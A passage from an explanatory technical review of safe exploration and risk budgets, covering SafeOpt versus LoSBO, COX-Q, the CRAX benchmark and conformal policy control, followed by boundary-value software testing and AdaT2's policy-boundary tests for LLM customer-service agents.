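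Engineers have therefore used fixed multipliers instead, typically 2, 3 or 4. The quadrotor study used 2 and the GoOSE experiments used 3. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt relied on such a rule of thumb, which invalidates the proof of safety. So the reported speeds of these algorithms come from versions without a safety guarantee.

To measure the consequences, the researchers generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on every function, with 20 trials per run. For these functions, the theorem requires a multiplier above 10, so a multiplier of 2 makes the bounds less than a fifth as wide as they should be. Final performance is the score of the setting the algorithm considers best, on a scale from 0% at the safety threshold to 100% at the true maximum.

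| Basis of the certificate | Runs with a violation, average over functions | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never start | Final performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplier of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
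| LoSBO (steepness and noise limits) | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

At B = 2.5 the guarantee is broken, even though the average chance of a violation, 0.86%, is below the 1% the researchers had set for δ. The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and for the worst function the chance is 13%. An engineer has only one machine, and would face that 13% risk if it behaved like the worst function.

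With the correct B there were no violations, but nearly a third of the runs never started and so learned nothing, because bounds that wide can prevent an algorithm from exploring. An engineer who sees this will be tempted to lower the multiplier until the algorithm starts exploring, which removes the protection.

Fiedler and colleagues' alternative, LoSBO, still uses the statistical model to choose trials, but not to decide which settings are safe. It certifies a new setting if the score measured at an earlier one, minus the largest possible noise and the largest possible drop over the distance between them, is still above the threshold. On the drone's dial, a measured score of 0.8 with noise of at most 0.1 would certify positions up to 0.35 units away. The engineer can therefore make the model's estimates as optimistic as they like without causing a violation. LoSBO also had the best final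 performance.

The algorithm's safety certificate is only as reliable as the figure for the function's steepness. In the experiments, the researchers calculated that figure from the function itself and added 10%, which nobody can do with a real machine. Still, an engineer is more likely to have a sound opinion about how fast a motor's response can change than about the norm of a function.

Working near the limit also causes false alarms. If the true score is barely above the limit, noise will often push the measurement below it, and an operator may stop the machine although nothing unsafe has happened. To prevent this, Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling the allowance for noise, which keeps the algorithm a little further from the limit.

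*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice as long as they depend on B. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proposes estimating B from the data, erring on the high side, and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. The estimate would have to be fairly tight to be useful, because doubling B more than doubled the share of runs that never started.

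All this effort makes sense when a single violation would do serious damage. If a crash only ends an experimental run and leaves the robot undamaged, Fiedler and colleagues recommend a different kind of algorithm that allows a few crashes to explore more aggressively and find a better policy.

### Spending a cost budget during training

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error, usually uses this more permissive kind of cost budget. Most algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes adjust the policy after costs have occurred. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) introduces COX-Q, an algorithm that adds a rule setting in advance how far each exploratory action may go.

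COX-Q keeps a policy for later use and explores by shifting that policy's actions. Neural networks estimate the future reward and cost of each action. As long as the estimated cost is within the limit, the algorithm shifts the action in the direction that promises the most reward, and it sets the size of the shift to

the smaller of the maximum shift and (limit − estimated cost) / (added cost per unit of shift).

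If the limit is 5, the estimated cost is 3 and each unit of shift adds a cost of 4, the agent may shift its action by 0.5 units, which brings the expected cost to 5. If the estimated cost is above the limit, the algorithm looks for a direction that should neither raise the cost nor lower the reward. If its average estimate still predicts a higher cost in that direction, it doesn't shift the action. COX-Q also adjusts the maximum shift according to recent costs, so that the agent tends to use its whole budget in safe regions.

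Li and colleagues tested this on four simulated walking robots that were allowed to exceed a speed limit in at most 5 of every 1,000 steps. Over ten training runs per robot, the rate of violations during exploration settled near this maximum, but the rate for the learned policy fell almost to zero.

It is less clear whether this exploration made the agent learn faster. When the researchers removed it and kept only the improved method for estimating rewards and costs, the agent still earned more reward than the competing algorithms. The researchers attribute the gain in reward mainly to the better estimates. The step rule clearly kept the training cost below the budget when the agent explored.

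The rule is only as good as the cost estimates. In navigation tasks where robots rarely hit anything, the networks had few examples of harm to learn from and underestimated its likelihood early in training. The agents then exceeded their limit in both training and tests. Li and colleagues regard these low estimates, rather than the method of exploration, as the main obstacle in such tasks. This is a serious weakness for real machines, because their designers generally make accidents rare, and an agent that has encountered no accidents may calculate that it has plenty of budget left.

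The most realistic experiments were in simulated traffic. Each algorithm trained for 512,000 steps in each of three situations, and the researchers then tested the learned policies on 2,000 trips. The training figures count collisions and departures from the road after the first 5,120 steps.

| Algorithm | Overtaking: unsafe events in training | Overtaking: collisions in tests | Intersection: unsafe events in training | Intersection: collisions in tests | T-junction: unsafe events in training | T-junction: collisions in tests |
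| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPPOPID | 3,697 | 331 | 4,969 | 183 | 5,513 | 195 |
| SACLag | 1,570 | 194 | 1,755 | 33 | 1,965 | 55 |
| CAL | 1,544 | 186 | 739 | 23 | 1,675 | 36 |
| ORAC | 3,215 | 97 | 3,589 | 18 | 3,837 | 28 |
| COX-Q | 1,665 | 99 | 1,123 | 12 | 1,794 | 21 |

At the intersection, COX-Q had 12 collisions in 2,000 test trips after 1,123 unsafe events in training. CAL, which has no special exploration rule, had 23 collisions after 739 unsafe events. When departures from the road are also counted, COX-Q had 10 fewer accidents than CAL per 2,000 test trips. If all these accidents are equally bad, COX-Q would make up for its 384 additional unsafe events in training after about 77,000 trips. It would take about 16,000 trips at the T-junction and about 2,700 for overtaking.

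More accidents in training didn't generally lead to safer driving. CPPOPID, which learns only from fresh experience, had the most accidents in both training and tests. ORAC, which explores without a safety limit during training, had about two to three times as many unsafe events as COX-Q. In tests, ORAC's car collided about as often as COX-Q's when overtaking and more often in the other two situations. It failed to reach its destination in time on 887 of 2,000 trips in the overtaking test.

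These results are weaker evidence about using up a budget than they seem. Li and colleagues set the cost limit close to zero, and the car's cost stayed above it throughout training. They also switched off the automatic adjustment of the maximum shift, which would otherwise have reduced exploration to nothing. The experiment therefore tested how COX-Q behaves when it is over its limit. Each algorithm also trained only once, and a second run could have produced quite different policies. Even if two policies were equally good, testing each on 2,000 trips would produce a gap as large as the one between 12 and 23 in about one comparison out of ten.

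### Learning speed and violations in CRAX

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how much differences between training runs affect results. CRAX is a set of eight simulated robot tasks that run fast enough on graphics processors for researchers to repeat each experiment many times. With two runs, the 95% confidence interval around an average result extended about 90% of that average in either direction. It extended 40% with three runs and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower after three runs than after 20 because the first three happened to give similar results.

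The researchers compared four safe-learning methods over 500 million steps, using ten random seeds and a cost limit of 25 per episode. They measured learning speed as the average reward over all of training divided by the best final reward on that task. They measured violation as the average excess over the limit divided by the limit. Periods below the limit counted as zero, so they couldn't offset earlier excesses.

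P3O, a method that raises the penalty for unsafe behavior when the agent exceeds the limit, learned fastest on average, with a score of 0.59. It also violated the limit most on every task where any method violated it, except one in which a robot circles a fixed point. On a task with a walking humanoid and a speed limit, its average excess was larger than the entire risk budget. The other methods with reported averages, PPOLag and PPOPID, scored 0.51 and 0.48. Both continuously adjust the penalty for unsafe behavior, and PPOPID uses a controller that damps overshooting. PPOPID violated the limit less than PPOLag on every task where either violated it, but learned slightly more slowly.

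Three of the four methods exceeded the humanoid's speed limit during training, but all four complied at the end, so comparing only the finished policies would have missed these violations.

The link between speed and violation doesn't hold on every task. When a robot had to push a block to a target, the fourth method, FOCOPS, learned faster than P3O and violated the limit less. But that ranking depends on ordinary tuning. In a separate test, the researchers reduced the size of the policy updates in P3O, PPOLag and PPOPID. The three methods' final rewards on the same task rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, more than FOCOPS earned. So P3O may have led the main comparison as much because the default settings suited it as because it took more risk.

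Changing the limit while keeping the algorithm the same isolates the effect of tolerance better. Tomilin and colleagues did this for PPOLag with limits of 15, 25 and 35. The agent adapted to each limit, and lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced its reward much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. As with the breakages in the egg-dropping problem, the first units of tolerance helped the most. However, this experiment measured reward at the end of training, and a looser limit may raise that reward simply by allowing the agent to act less safely. On two of the eight tasks, even an algorithm that ignored safety stayed within the limit of 25, so a larger allowance could not have helped.

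## An algorithm that takes a declared tolerance and acts up to it

Conformal policy control, which Prinster and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, calculates how far a user can move from a reference policy towards a new one. The user supplies a reference policy whose risk is already acceptable, records of what happened under it, a new policy expected to earn more reward, and a tolerance α. The algorithm doesn't need the figure for an unknown function's roughness that an engineer needs to use SafeOpt safely, or the neural network's estimates of future cost that COX-Q depends on.

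### How choosing a policy biases its risk estimate

A simpler method is to estimate the risk of many candidate policies and deploy the boldest one that appears to comply. Suppose a company has a tolerance of 12% and ten candidates that each actually break a safety rule in 15% of cases. It estimates each candidate's risk from a separate set of 100 cases. Any one candidate has about one chance in four of showing 12 violations or fewer, so the chance that at least one passes is about 94%. None of the estimates is biased by itself, but the company deploys a policy because its estimate came out too low. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Fresh tests of the chosen policy would reveal the error, but the company would have to let a possibly unsafe policy act to run them.

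Prinster and colleagues avoid such tests by using how often the old and new policies would choose each action. The designer can compute this exactly, even though nobody can be sure how the world will respond to the action. If nothing else changes, the old records and what will happen under the new policy differ only in how often each action is chosen.

### Moving from the reference policy towards the new one

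Suppose a warehouse robot can take a detour, a side aisle or the main aisle. Its reference policy chooses them with probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, while a new, faster policy would use 20%, 30% and 50%. The chance of bumping into someone is zero on the detour, 10% in the side aisle and 40% in the main aisle, so the overall risk is 3.5% under the reference policy and 23% under the new one. The owner's tolerance is 12%.

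The *likelihood ratio* of a route is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Here the ratios are 0.25, 2 and 10. With them, the owner can use old records to estimate the new policy's bump rate before it makes any trips. In 1,000 trips under the reference policy, the robot would typically have 15 bumps in the side aisle and 20 in the main aisle. The new policy would use the side aisle twice as often and the main aisle ten times as often, so the owner counts each side-aisle bump twice and each main-aisle bump ten times. This gives 15 × 2 + 20 × 10 = 230 bumps per 1,000 trips, or 23%.

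To find a policy between the two, the algorithm caps the ratio at a number β. Each route gets the smaller of its probability under the new policy and β times its probability under the reference policy. With β = 2, this gives 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10. These add up to 0.60, so the algorithm divides each by 0.60 to get probabilities of 33.3%, 50% and 16.7%.

| Cap β | Detour | Side aisle | Main aisle | Chance of a bump |
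| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 (reference policy) | 80% | 15% | 5% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 50% | 16.7% | 11.7% |
| 4 | 28.6% | 42.9% | 28.6% | 15.7% |
| 10 (new policy) | 20% | 30% | 50% | 23% |

An owner who knew these risks exactly could set β at about 2.14, where the chance of a bump is 12%.

To find this point, the algorithm starts with the smallest, safest cap, raises it step by step, and stops before the first value at which the estimated risk exceeds the tolerance. Searching down from the largest cap would give the same result for the robot, because its risk rises steadily with β. In other problems, the estimated risk may rise above the tolerance, dip below it and rise again. A downward search could then stop at the dip, which might only be noise in the data.

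The robot's software can choose a route by *rejection sampling*, in which it draws routes from the new policy until it accepts one. At β = 2 it always accepts the detour or the side aisle, but accepts the main aisle only one time in five. About 60% of draws are accepted. Rejected draws use a little computing time but endanger nobody, because the robot hasn't moved yet. With three routes, the software could just use the probabilities in the table. Rejection sampling becomes useful when the policy is a language model that can produce more sequences than anyone could list. The owner can also change the tolerance without retraining either policy.

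### Allowing for limited data

So far the example has treated the estimated risks as exact. To allow for errors, Prinster and colleagues build on *conformal risk control*, a method for choosing a setting from past cases. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, explains the original version. It assumes that each case has a loss between 0 and 1, and that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. The user picks the boldest setting for which

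(total loss in n past cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 is the loss on the next case, assumed to be as large as possible. With 99 past cases and a tolerance of 5%, the past losses may add up to at most 4.

The proof compares this rule with an imaginary operator who can already see the next case. She picks the least cautious setting at which the average loss over all 100 cases is at most 5%. If the cases come in random order, each is equally likely to be the next one, so her expected loss on the next case is also at most 5%. A real user, who assumes the worst about that case, always picks the same setting or a more cautious one. Since more caution never increases the loss, the real user's expected loss is at most 5% too.

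The last step fails if a more cautious setting can increase the loss, and starting the search from the most cautious setting doesn't fully fix this. Prinster and colleagues construct an example with three cases and four settings. Whichever case comes last, a user relying on the other two chooses the setting at which the last case has its largest loss. The average loss is then 1.5 times the tolerance.

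Conformal policy control combines the imaginary worst case with the likelihood ratios. It adds one trip to the records, with the largest possible loss and the largest weight that any route could have. At β = 2, a detour in the old records has a weight of 0.42 (its new probability divided by its old one), and a trip through either aisle has a weight of 3.33. If 1,000 records contain the expected 35 bumps, the estimate is

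(35 × 3.33 + 3.33) / (1,000 + 3.33) = 12.0%.

This narrowly passes, and the search stops at a cap of about 2.02. With only 200 records in the same proportions, it would stop at 1.56, where the true risk is 10.7%. With seven records and no bumps, the imaginary trip alone would raise the estimate to at least one eighth, or 12.5%, so the robot would keep to its reference policy. The algorithm thus uses more of the tolerance as evidence accumulates.

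The possible severity of a violation matters even if nothing severe has happened yet. Suppose the worst collision would be as bad as 100 ordinary bumps, and the tolerance is 0.12 ordinary bumps per trip. After 1,000 trips with 35 ordinary bumps, the estimate for the reference policy would be (35 + 100) / 1,001, or about 0.13, so even the reference policy would fail the test. The calculation is impossible if the possible harm has no upper limit.

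### What the guarantee promises

With exact weights, Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how unstable the cap is. More precisely, ε is the average relative change in β when one record replaces another. With α at 12%, B at 1 and ε at 5%, the bound is 16.4%. If ε is 1%, the bound is 12.9%. So the algorithm doesn't quite guarantee the declared tolerance. A user who needs a firm 12% and expects ε to be 5% would have to declare about 7.4%.

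In the robot example, the instability comes from changes in the number of bumps. One more bump among the 200 records would lower the cap from 1.56 to 1.18, while one more among 1,000 records would lower it only from 2.02 to 1.86. Many other replacements, such as one detour for another, change nothing, which keeps the average down.

In a related problem, the user adjusts a setting that affects the loss directly. According to Angelopoulos, the excess in this problem is, in general, roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of past cases. If the loss changes smoothly and crosses the limit cleanly, the excess is roughly inversely proportional to the number of cases itself. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, find an excess of order √(log m / n) for m candidate settings and n cases. Four times as many cases would halve it, while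 going from 10 to 100 settings would increase it by about 40%.

For policies, the cap on the likelihood ratio provides the smoothness that the proof requires. Raising β by 10% can't change the probability of any action by more than 10%. The designer can check this without knowing anything about the warehouse, whereas the guarantee for adjustable settings requires an assumption about how quickly harm changes.

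### Four experiments

Only one of the four experiments measures how fast an algorithm learns. It concerns *active learning*, in which the algorithm chooses which records to learn from. Prinster and colleagues used data on a robot arm, the noise from aircraft wing sections, and Americans' use of medical care. The algorithm started with 48 records, about 38 to train a model and 10 to calibrate the cap, and then chose 10 more, one at a time. By default it preferred records about which the model was uncertain, which tended to be unusual. The researchers labelled about half of all records "infeasible", mostly unusual ones, and set a tolerance of 20% for choosing infeasible records.

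The algorithm kept to this tolerance, and the model's error on separate test records fell. In some cases, the error was lower than without control, so the model had learned more from the same number of records. This is evidence that a limit can speed up learning, but the researchers had also added noise to the infeasible records, which made them less useful to learn from. In a real problem, the records near a limit might be the most informative. The runs were also short, with about five of the ten new records going into training on average. Since the researchers used only one tolerance, the experiment can't show whether the model would have learned more or less under a looser limit.

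The sequence-design experiment measured reward. Its task imitates protein design, in which a laboratory can't produce some of the proposed proteins. A small language model proposed strings of 32 symbols. Strings scored well if they contained certain hidden patterns and were infeasible if they contained forbidden pairs of neighbouring symbols. The reference policy had learned from about 100,000 strings that a simpler search method had generated. The researchers then trained the model further over 20 rounds, each time rewarding it for better strings.

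Without control, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. With tolerances above 60%, the algorithm found slightly better strings than it did without control, probably because it wasted fewer samples. When 60% of proposals are infeasible, 40 out of 100 are left to learn from, compared with 20 when 80% are infeasible. The researchers deliberately chose a training method known to produce many infeasible strings, which made control harder but also made the uncontrolled version easier to beat. A tolerance of 60% makes sense here only because an infeasible string wastes a sample and does no other harm.

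An appendix tests a standard optimiser with and without conformal policy control on an artificial function of two variables, with a tolerance of 40% violations. The optimiser has a "temperature" setting that controls how strongly it favours the most promising points. On its own, it exceeded the tolerance at all three temperatures tested, and none of these temperatures corresponds to a particular level of risk. With conformal policy control added, the reward was similar or better and violations stayed well below 40%, so the algorithm left much of its tolerance unused.

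The experiment with medical answers tested the researchers' extension of conformal risk control and involved no exploration. The method sets a confidence threshold for removing doubtful claims from a chatbot's answers. The loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false, and a stricter threshold can increase it. If an answer contains five claims and the chatbot is most confident about the only false one, keeping all five gives a loss of 20%, while a threshold that leaves only the false claim gives a loss of 100%.

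At 20 tolerances from 0.5% to 10%, the average share of false claims stayed at or below the limit, and the filter kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods did. No patient was at risk, because the questions and answers came from an archive. "False" here means only that GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had also written the answers, judged that a reference answer didn't support the claim. A language model had written some of the reference answers too.

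### Average and per-case guarantees

A policy can meet an average limit while exposing some people to much more risk than others. At β = 2, the robot's overall risk is 11.7%, but each trip through the main aisle still has a 40% chance of a bump. The robot also goes there more than three times as often as under the reference policy, so the people who work there are bumped more than three times as often. Prinster and colleagues say their guarantee is suited to deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, and is less informative about whether a particular action is safe in a particular situation.

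*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) studies a similar problem in medicine and public policy. If a treatment benefits 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount, a planner who maximises average welfare would treat everyone. The paper's method instead limits the probability that a person receives the treatment and is worse off for it. Nobody can observe this harm directly because a person can't be both treated and untreated, so the method relies on outcomes that can stand in for it.

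This protects individuals better, but it is still an average over people. The average includes those the rule assesses but decides not to treat, so with a limit of 5% and a rule that treats one person in ten, up to half of those treated could be harmed. Jin and Egami point out that treating a random 5% of people would also satisfy the limit, although it would do little good.

The risk guarantee of conformal policy control is also an average over the sets of records that the user might have collected. If half of all possible sets led to a policy with a risk of 2% and the other half to one with a risk of 22%, the average would be 12%. But a user has only one set and can't tell which half it belongs to. *Seldonian algorithms*, which Prinster and colleagues discuss, instead guarantee with a probability of, say, 95% that the policy they return stays within the risk limit. They are more conservative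 as a result, and return no policy if the evidence is too weak. Unlike the cap on the likelihood ratio, they also can't make an existing unsafe policy safer.

### What has to be true in advance

The old records come from the situations in which the reference policy acted. If the warehouse becomes busier and every chance of a bump doubles, the policy at β = 2 has a risk of 23.3%, but the likelihood ratios do not reflect the increase because neither policy has changed. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for such shifts and recalibrating when they occur. A bolder policy might itself cause a shift, for example if workers start to avoid the main aisle or customers ask a more forthcoming chatbot riskier questions.

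The user also needs a reference policy whose risk is within the tolerance. The researchers consider this a mild requirement, since a user who knows little can set the tolerance α loosely and start from any reasonable baseline. That may be fine when the risk is wasted samples. If people could get hurt, however, the user would be choosing the tolerance to fit the available policy rather than deciding how much harm is acceptable.

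The reference policy must also sometimes take every action that the new one might take. If the robot had never used the main aisle, no cap would let it start, because any multiple of zero is zero. The algorithm therefore explores by making rare actions more common. A designer can add a small chance of each missing action to the reference policy, but someone then has to accept the risk of trying those actions for the first time.

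After the first round, the records come from several policies, each of which depended on earlier results. Computing the exact weights then requires summing over every order in which the records could have appeared, and 20 records have about 2.4 quintillion orders. Prinster and colleagues instead treat the records as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies. They also estimate the largest possible weight from a sample of proposed actions, which may miss the true maximum. Their theorem assumes exact weights, so it doesn't strictly cover the versions they ran over several rounds. Their tests suggest that the approximation works on the tasks they tried.

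Finally, the tolerance applies separately to each round, so it doesn't cap the total harm, just as a per-action limit doesn't. In *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026) instead set one budget for a whole series of updates, which limits the expected number of times a newly deployed policy is worse than the one it replaces.

A strict budget of this kind requires little extra waiting. In the model, the average improvement grows in proportion to the time between updates, but the random variation grows only with the square root of that time. Suppose one week of new data brings an average improvement equal to its standard deviation. Waiting about 5.4 weeks then reduces the chance of a harmful update to 1%, and waiting 9.5 weeks reduces it to 0.1%. Each further tenfold reduction takes about four more weeks. The model assumes that new data arrive at the same rate whichever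 policy is in use, so it doesn't cover an agent that has to take risks to get its data. The budget also counts all harmful updates equally, no matter how much worse they make a treatment policy.

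## Comparisons of software tests placed at the boundary

A software tester usually knows where a limit should be and checks whether the program puts it there, while someone who tunes a drone or looks for a tolerable dose has to find the limit. Since at least the 1970s, testers have favoured *boundary tests*, whose inputs lie at or next to a line where the required behaviour changes. Researchers have compared these tests with others, and the results give a rough estimate of how much faster boundary tests find faults.

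### An off-by-one error

Suppose a website must admit anyone aged 18 or over, but a programmer writes the condition as "over 18". The program then turns away people who are exactly 18 and treats everyone else correctly. A tester who tries the ages 17, 18 and 19 finds the fault with the second input. A tester who picks whole numbers from 0 to 99 at random has a 1% chance of finding it per test, and would need 69 tests for a 50% chance and 299 for a 95% chance. If the program accepted any of the 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit number, random testing would almost never find the fault.

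Each of the three ages can expose a different mistake:

| Condition in the program | Age 17 | Age 18 | Age 19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 or over (correct) | refuses | admits | admits |
| over 18 | refuses | refuses (wrong) | admits |
| 17 or over | admits (wrong) | admits | admits |
| exactly 18 | refuses | admits | refuses (wrong) |

Software often fails at the boundaries between groups of inputs that it should treat differently, as Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026) note in *Understanding on the Edge*. One likely reason is that boundary faults are harder to notice than others. If a program starts treating users as adults at slightly the wrong age, the error affects only the few inputs near that age and may stay hidden for years, whereas people soon notice a mistake in how it treats adults in general because it affects most users.

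### Both sides of the line

In *equivalence partitioning*, testers divide the inputs into classes that the program should treat alike and test one input from each. For the website, they might pick 10 and 40, and the faulty program would pass. In *boundary value analysis*, they instead test inputs at the edges of the classes, here 17 and 18, and often a value one step further in.

*Domain testing* applies the same idea to conditions on several inputs at once. *Boundary Value Test Input Generation Using Prompt Engineering with LLMs* (Guo, Li and Tsuchiya, 2025) gives the example a + b ≤ 5. Its boundary is a line, so no single value of a or b marks it. A tester might try two points on the line, (0, 5) and (5, 0), and one point just beyond it, (3, 3). If the program mistakenly uses a + b < 5, either point on the line exposes the fault. If it uses a + 2b ≤ 5, which tilts the line, only (0, 5)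 exposes the fault. If it uses a + b ≤ 6, only (3, 3) does.

A tester who tried only permitted values near the limit would miss that last fault. On the website, she would test ages 18 and 19 and not notice if the program also admitted 17-year-olds. Testing just inside a limit can show that a system handles permitted requests correctly, but it can't find the often more dangerous faults that let forbidden requests through.

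### Reid's avionics study

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, compared partition testing with random sampling and found, against intuition, that partitioning added little. According to a later survey of the debate, *Combination Testing Strategies* (Grindal, Offutt and Andler, 2004), they stressed that partition testing can be no better than the information used to divide inputs into classes. If an input that causes a failure looks like the rest of its class, a tester who picks one member will probably miss it.

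Many experiments comparing test methods used artificial faults or depended on the skill of the people who wrote the tests. Reid (1997) avoided both problems in *Software Component Testing*, his doctoral work. He searched the problem reports of an avionics system of about 20,000 lines, already in operation, for faults that tests of single modules could have caught. For each fault, he worked out which inputs would make the module fail and which inputs a given method would let a tester choose. The share of the permitted inputs that would cause a failure was the probability that a tester following the method would find the fault. For example, if a method allowed any age from 18 to 99 as the test for adults, and only 18 failed, the probability would be 1 in 82. Reid calculated these probabilities without running any tests, so neither skill nor luck affected the result.

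| Method | Average chance of detection, first analysis | Tests per module | Average chance, three faults removed | Tests per module |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary value analysis | 0.79 | 13.6 | 0.75 | 13.7 |
| Equivalence partitioning | 0.33 | 7.6 | 0.16 | 5.1 |
| Best method based on the code's structure | | | 0.17 | 4.7 |

In Reid's experiment, random testing needed about 50,000 tests per module to match boundary value analysis, more than 3,000 times as many as boundary value analysis used. But it needed only eight to match partitioning in the first analysis, and in the second, six random tests did better than partitioning and all the structural methods. Grindal and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence for partition testing over random testing, but Reid's figures support this only for boundary value analysis.

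Reid removed three faults because the original developers should have caught them. The developers had tested every branch of the code, but their test set-up gave some variables the wrong values, which hid the faults. Every systematic method would have found these three with certainty, so removing them lowered the averages. The size of the drop implies that he started with only about 15 to 20 faults.

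The study may also favour boundary tests. The modules had already passed branch testing, which removes many faults that affect large groups of inputs, so an unusually large share of the remaining faults may have been at boundaries. Reid therefore recommended boundary value analysis as a complement to branch testing, and warned against applying his results to other systems. He didn't weigh the faults by how much harm they could do, and even boundary tests would always have missed some. Still, small differences in the effort of writing a test can't explain a gap between 14 tests and 50,000.

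### Searching for boundaries automatically

Boundary value analysis requires knowing where the boundaries are, which is difficult when a specification is vague or the inputs are complicated. Some newer tools look for boundaries by running the program and searching for pairs of very similar inputs that give very different outputs. For example, if a program displays 999 bytes as "999 B" and 1,000 bytes as "1.0 kB", such a tool would report the pair as a likely boundary.

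These tools find where behaviour changes, but a person still has to decide whether it should change there. On the faulty website, the search would report a boundary between 18 and 19, and only someone who knows the rule would see that it belongs between 17 and 18. Akbarova and colleagues asked 27 software professionals to rate GPT-4.1's explanations of such pairs. About 64% of the ratings were positive and 17% were negative. One explanation, about dates, contained an invented claim.

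Guo and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, write the tests themselves. They planted between 18 and 34 faults in each of eight small programs, and asked the model for 50 boundary tests and, separately, for 50 tests of any kind. Averaged over the programs and three attempts, the boundary tests caught 78% of the faults and the general tests 82%. Fifty random tests caught 48%. The general tests did so well partly because the model included boundary values without being asked. When asked for boundary tests, it didn't analyse the boundaries thoroughly. Because both sets contained boundary inputs, the comparison is weak evidence on whether such inputs are better.

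The researchers counted a fault as found if any test took a different path through the faulty program than through the correct one. Real testers have no correct version to compare with and must recognise a wrong output, so they would probably find fewer faults.

Larger studies have found mixed results on how well automatic tests cover unusual inputs. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four language models write 14,320 tests for complex Java functions. The tests that ran successfully included a missing input in only 35% of the cases where one was relevant, a negative input in 24% and an empty input in 39%. Pinto, Faria and colleagues (2026) took boundary values from formal specifications. Their tool, *DSpec2Test*, caught 93.9% of 131 planted faults, compared with 82.4% for a tool that derives its tests from the code, but it wrote about four times as many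 tests. The researchers didn't measure how many faults its boundary values caught that its partitions would have missed.

### AdaT2: boundary tests for conversational agents

A customer-service agent built on a language model has boundaries too, but they are in conversations. Its *policy*, meaning here its written rules, might let it change a customer's account only after the customer gives two of four identifying details. The boundary is then between customers who give only one detail, such as a date of birth, and those who give a second, such as a phone number.

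Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) built *AdaT2* to find and test such boundaries without access to the agent's instructions or code. A language model first plays the customer in 24 exploratory conversations. Agents often explain their rules when they refuse a request, and AdaT2 records these explanations as *statements*, each containing one condition and the behaviour that should follow from it. For example, an airline agent might explain that all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class. AdaT2 then removes any statement that the agent's reply doesn't support.

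AdaT2 then writes a plain test for each of up to 150 statements. To reach other boundaries, or the other side of the same one, it combines a statement with one of 91 instructions for changing a test, such as "omit one required input". For the identity rule, this leaves the customer with one detail instead of two, so the agent should refuse. Another instruction has the customer approve only part of a proposed change. In one run, this produced a customer who wanted both flights moved to economy but approved the change for only one. The agent should have replied that this wasn't possible.

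Some combinations are useless, such as an instruction to set a number to zero when the request contains no number. The 126 statements and 91 instructions form 11,466 combinations, and a run may try at most 400. AdaT2 treats the choice of instruction as a bandit problem, like the company that tried out new strategies. It first picks a statement that differs from those it has already used. For each instruction, it then estimates how often the instruction yields a test and how well the agent does on those tests. It multiplies optimistic versions of the two estimates, applies a penalty for repeated use, and chooses the instruction with the highest result. Because the estimates are optimistic, instructions with little evidence against them get a chance.

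A test scores 1 if the agent passes it, 0.5 if the result is unclear and 0 if the agent fails. Although AdaT2 looks for faults, Lin and colleagues reward passes because they assume that the agent usually follows its rules, so a failure often means that the test expected the wrong behaviour. Rewarding failures could teach AdaT2 to write bad tests. However, rewarding passes may steer it away from an instruction that has just exposed a real fault.

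Learning helped AdaT2 less than its description suggests. AdaT2 needed about 52 attempts to write 50 altered tests for the airline agent, and choosing combinations at random took about 23 more. A version that never updated its initial ranking of the instructions took only about three more than the full version. For a retail agent, this version was as fast as the full one. Most of the saving therefore came from knowing in advance which instructions usually apply. Learning may still have improved the tests, since the version without it produced fewer valid ones for the airline agent.

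Lin and colleagues compared AdaT2 with AgentEval, an earlier tool that maps the agent's activities from the same conversations and writes tests for each part of the map. They counted a test as valid only if the agent's own rules, tools or reference documents define the expected behaviour. To measure fault detection, they made eight faulty copies of two agents, each with one rule rewritten.

| Agent | Tool | Tests | Valid, with explicitly defined expectations | Boundaries tested | Boundaries tested on both sides | Planted faults detected |
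| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | AdaT2 | 300 | 83.3% | 75 | 13 | 8 of 8 |
| Airline | AgentEval | 90 | 55.6% | 71 | 7 | 5 of 8 |
| Banking | AdaT2 | 300 | 81.7% | 147 | 11 | |
| Banking | AgentEval | 91 | 68.1% | 82 | 19 | |
| Retail | AdaT2 | 276 | 77.2% | 71 | 15 | 4 of 8 |
| Retail | AgentEval | 83 | 66.3% | 70 | 7 | 2 of 8 |
| Telecom | AdaT2 | 300 | 62.7% | 77 | 7 | |
| Telecom | AgentEval | 86 | 47.7% | 64 | 1 | |

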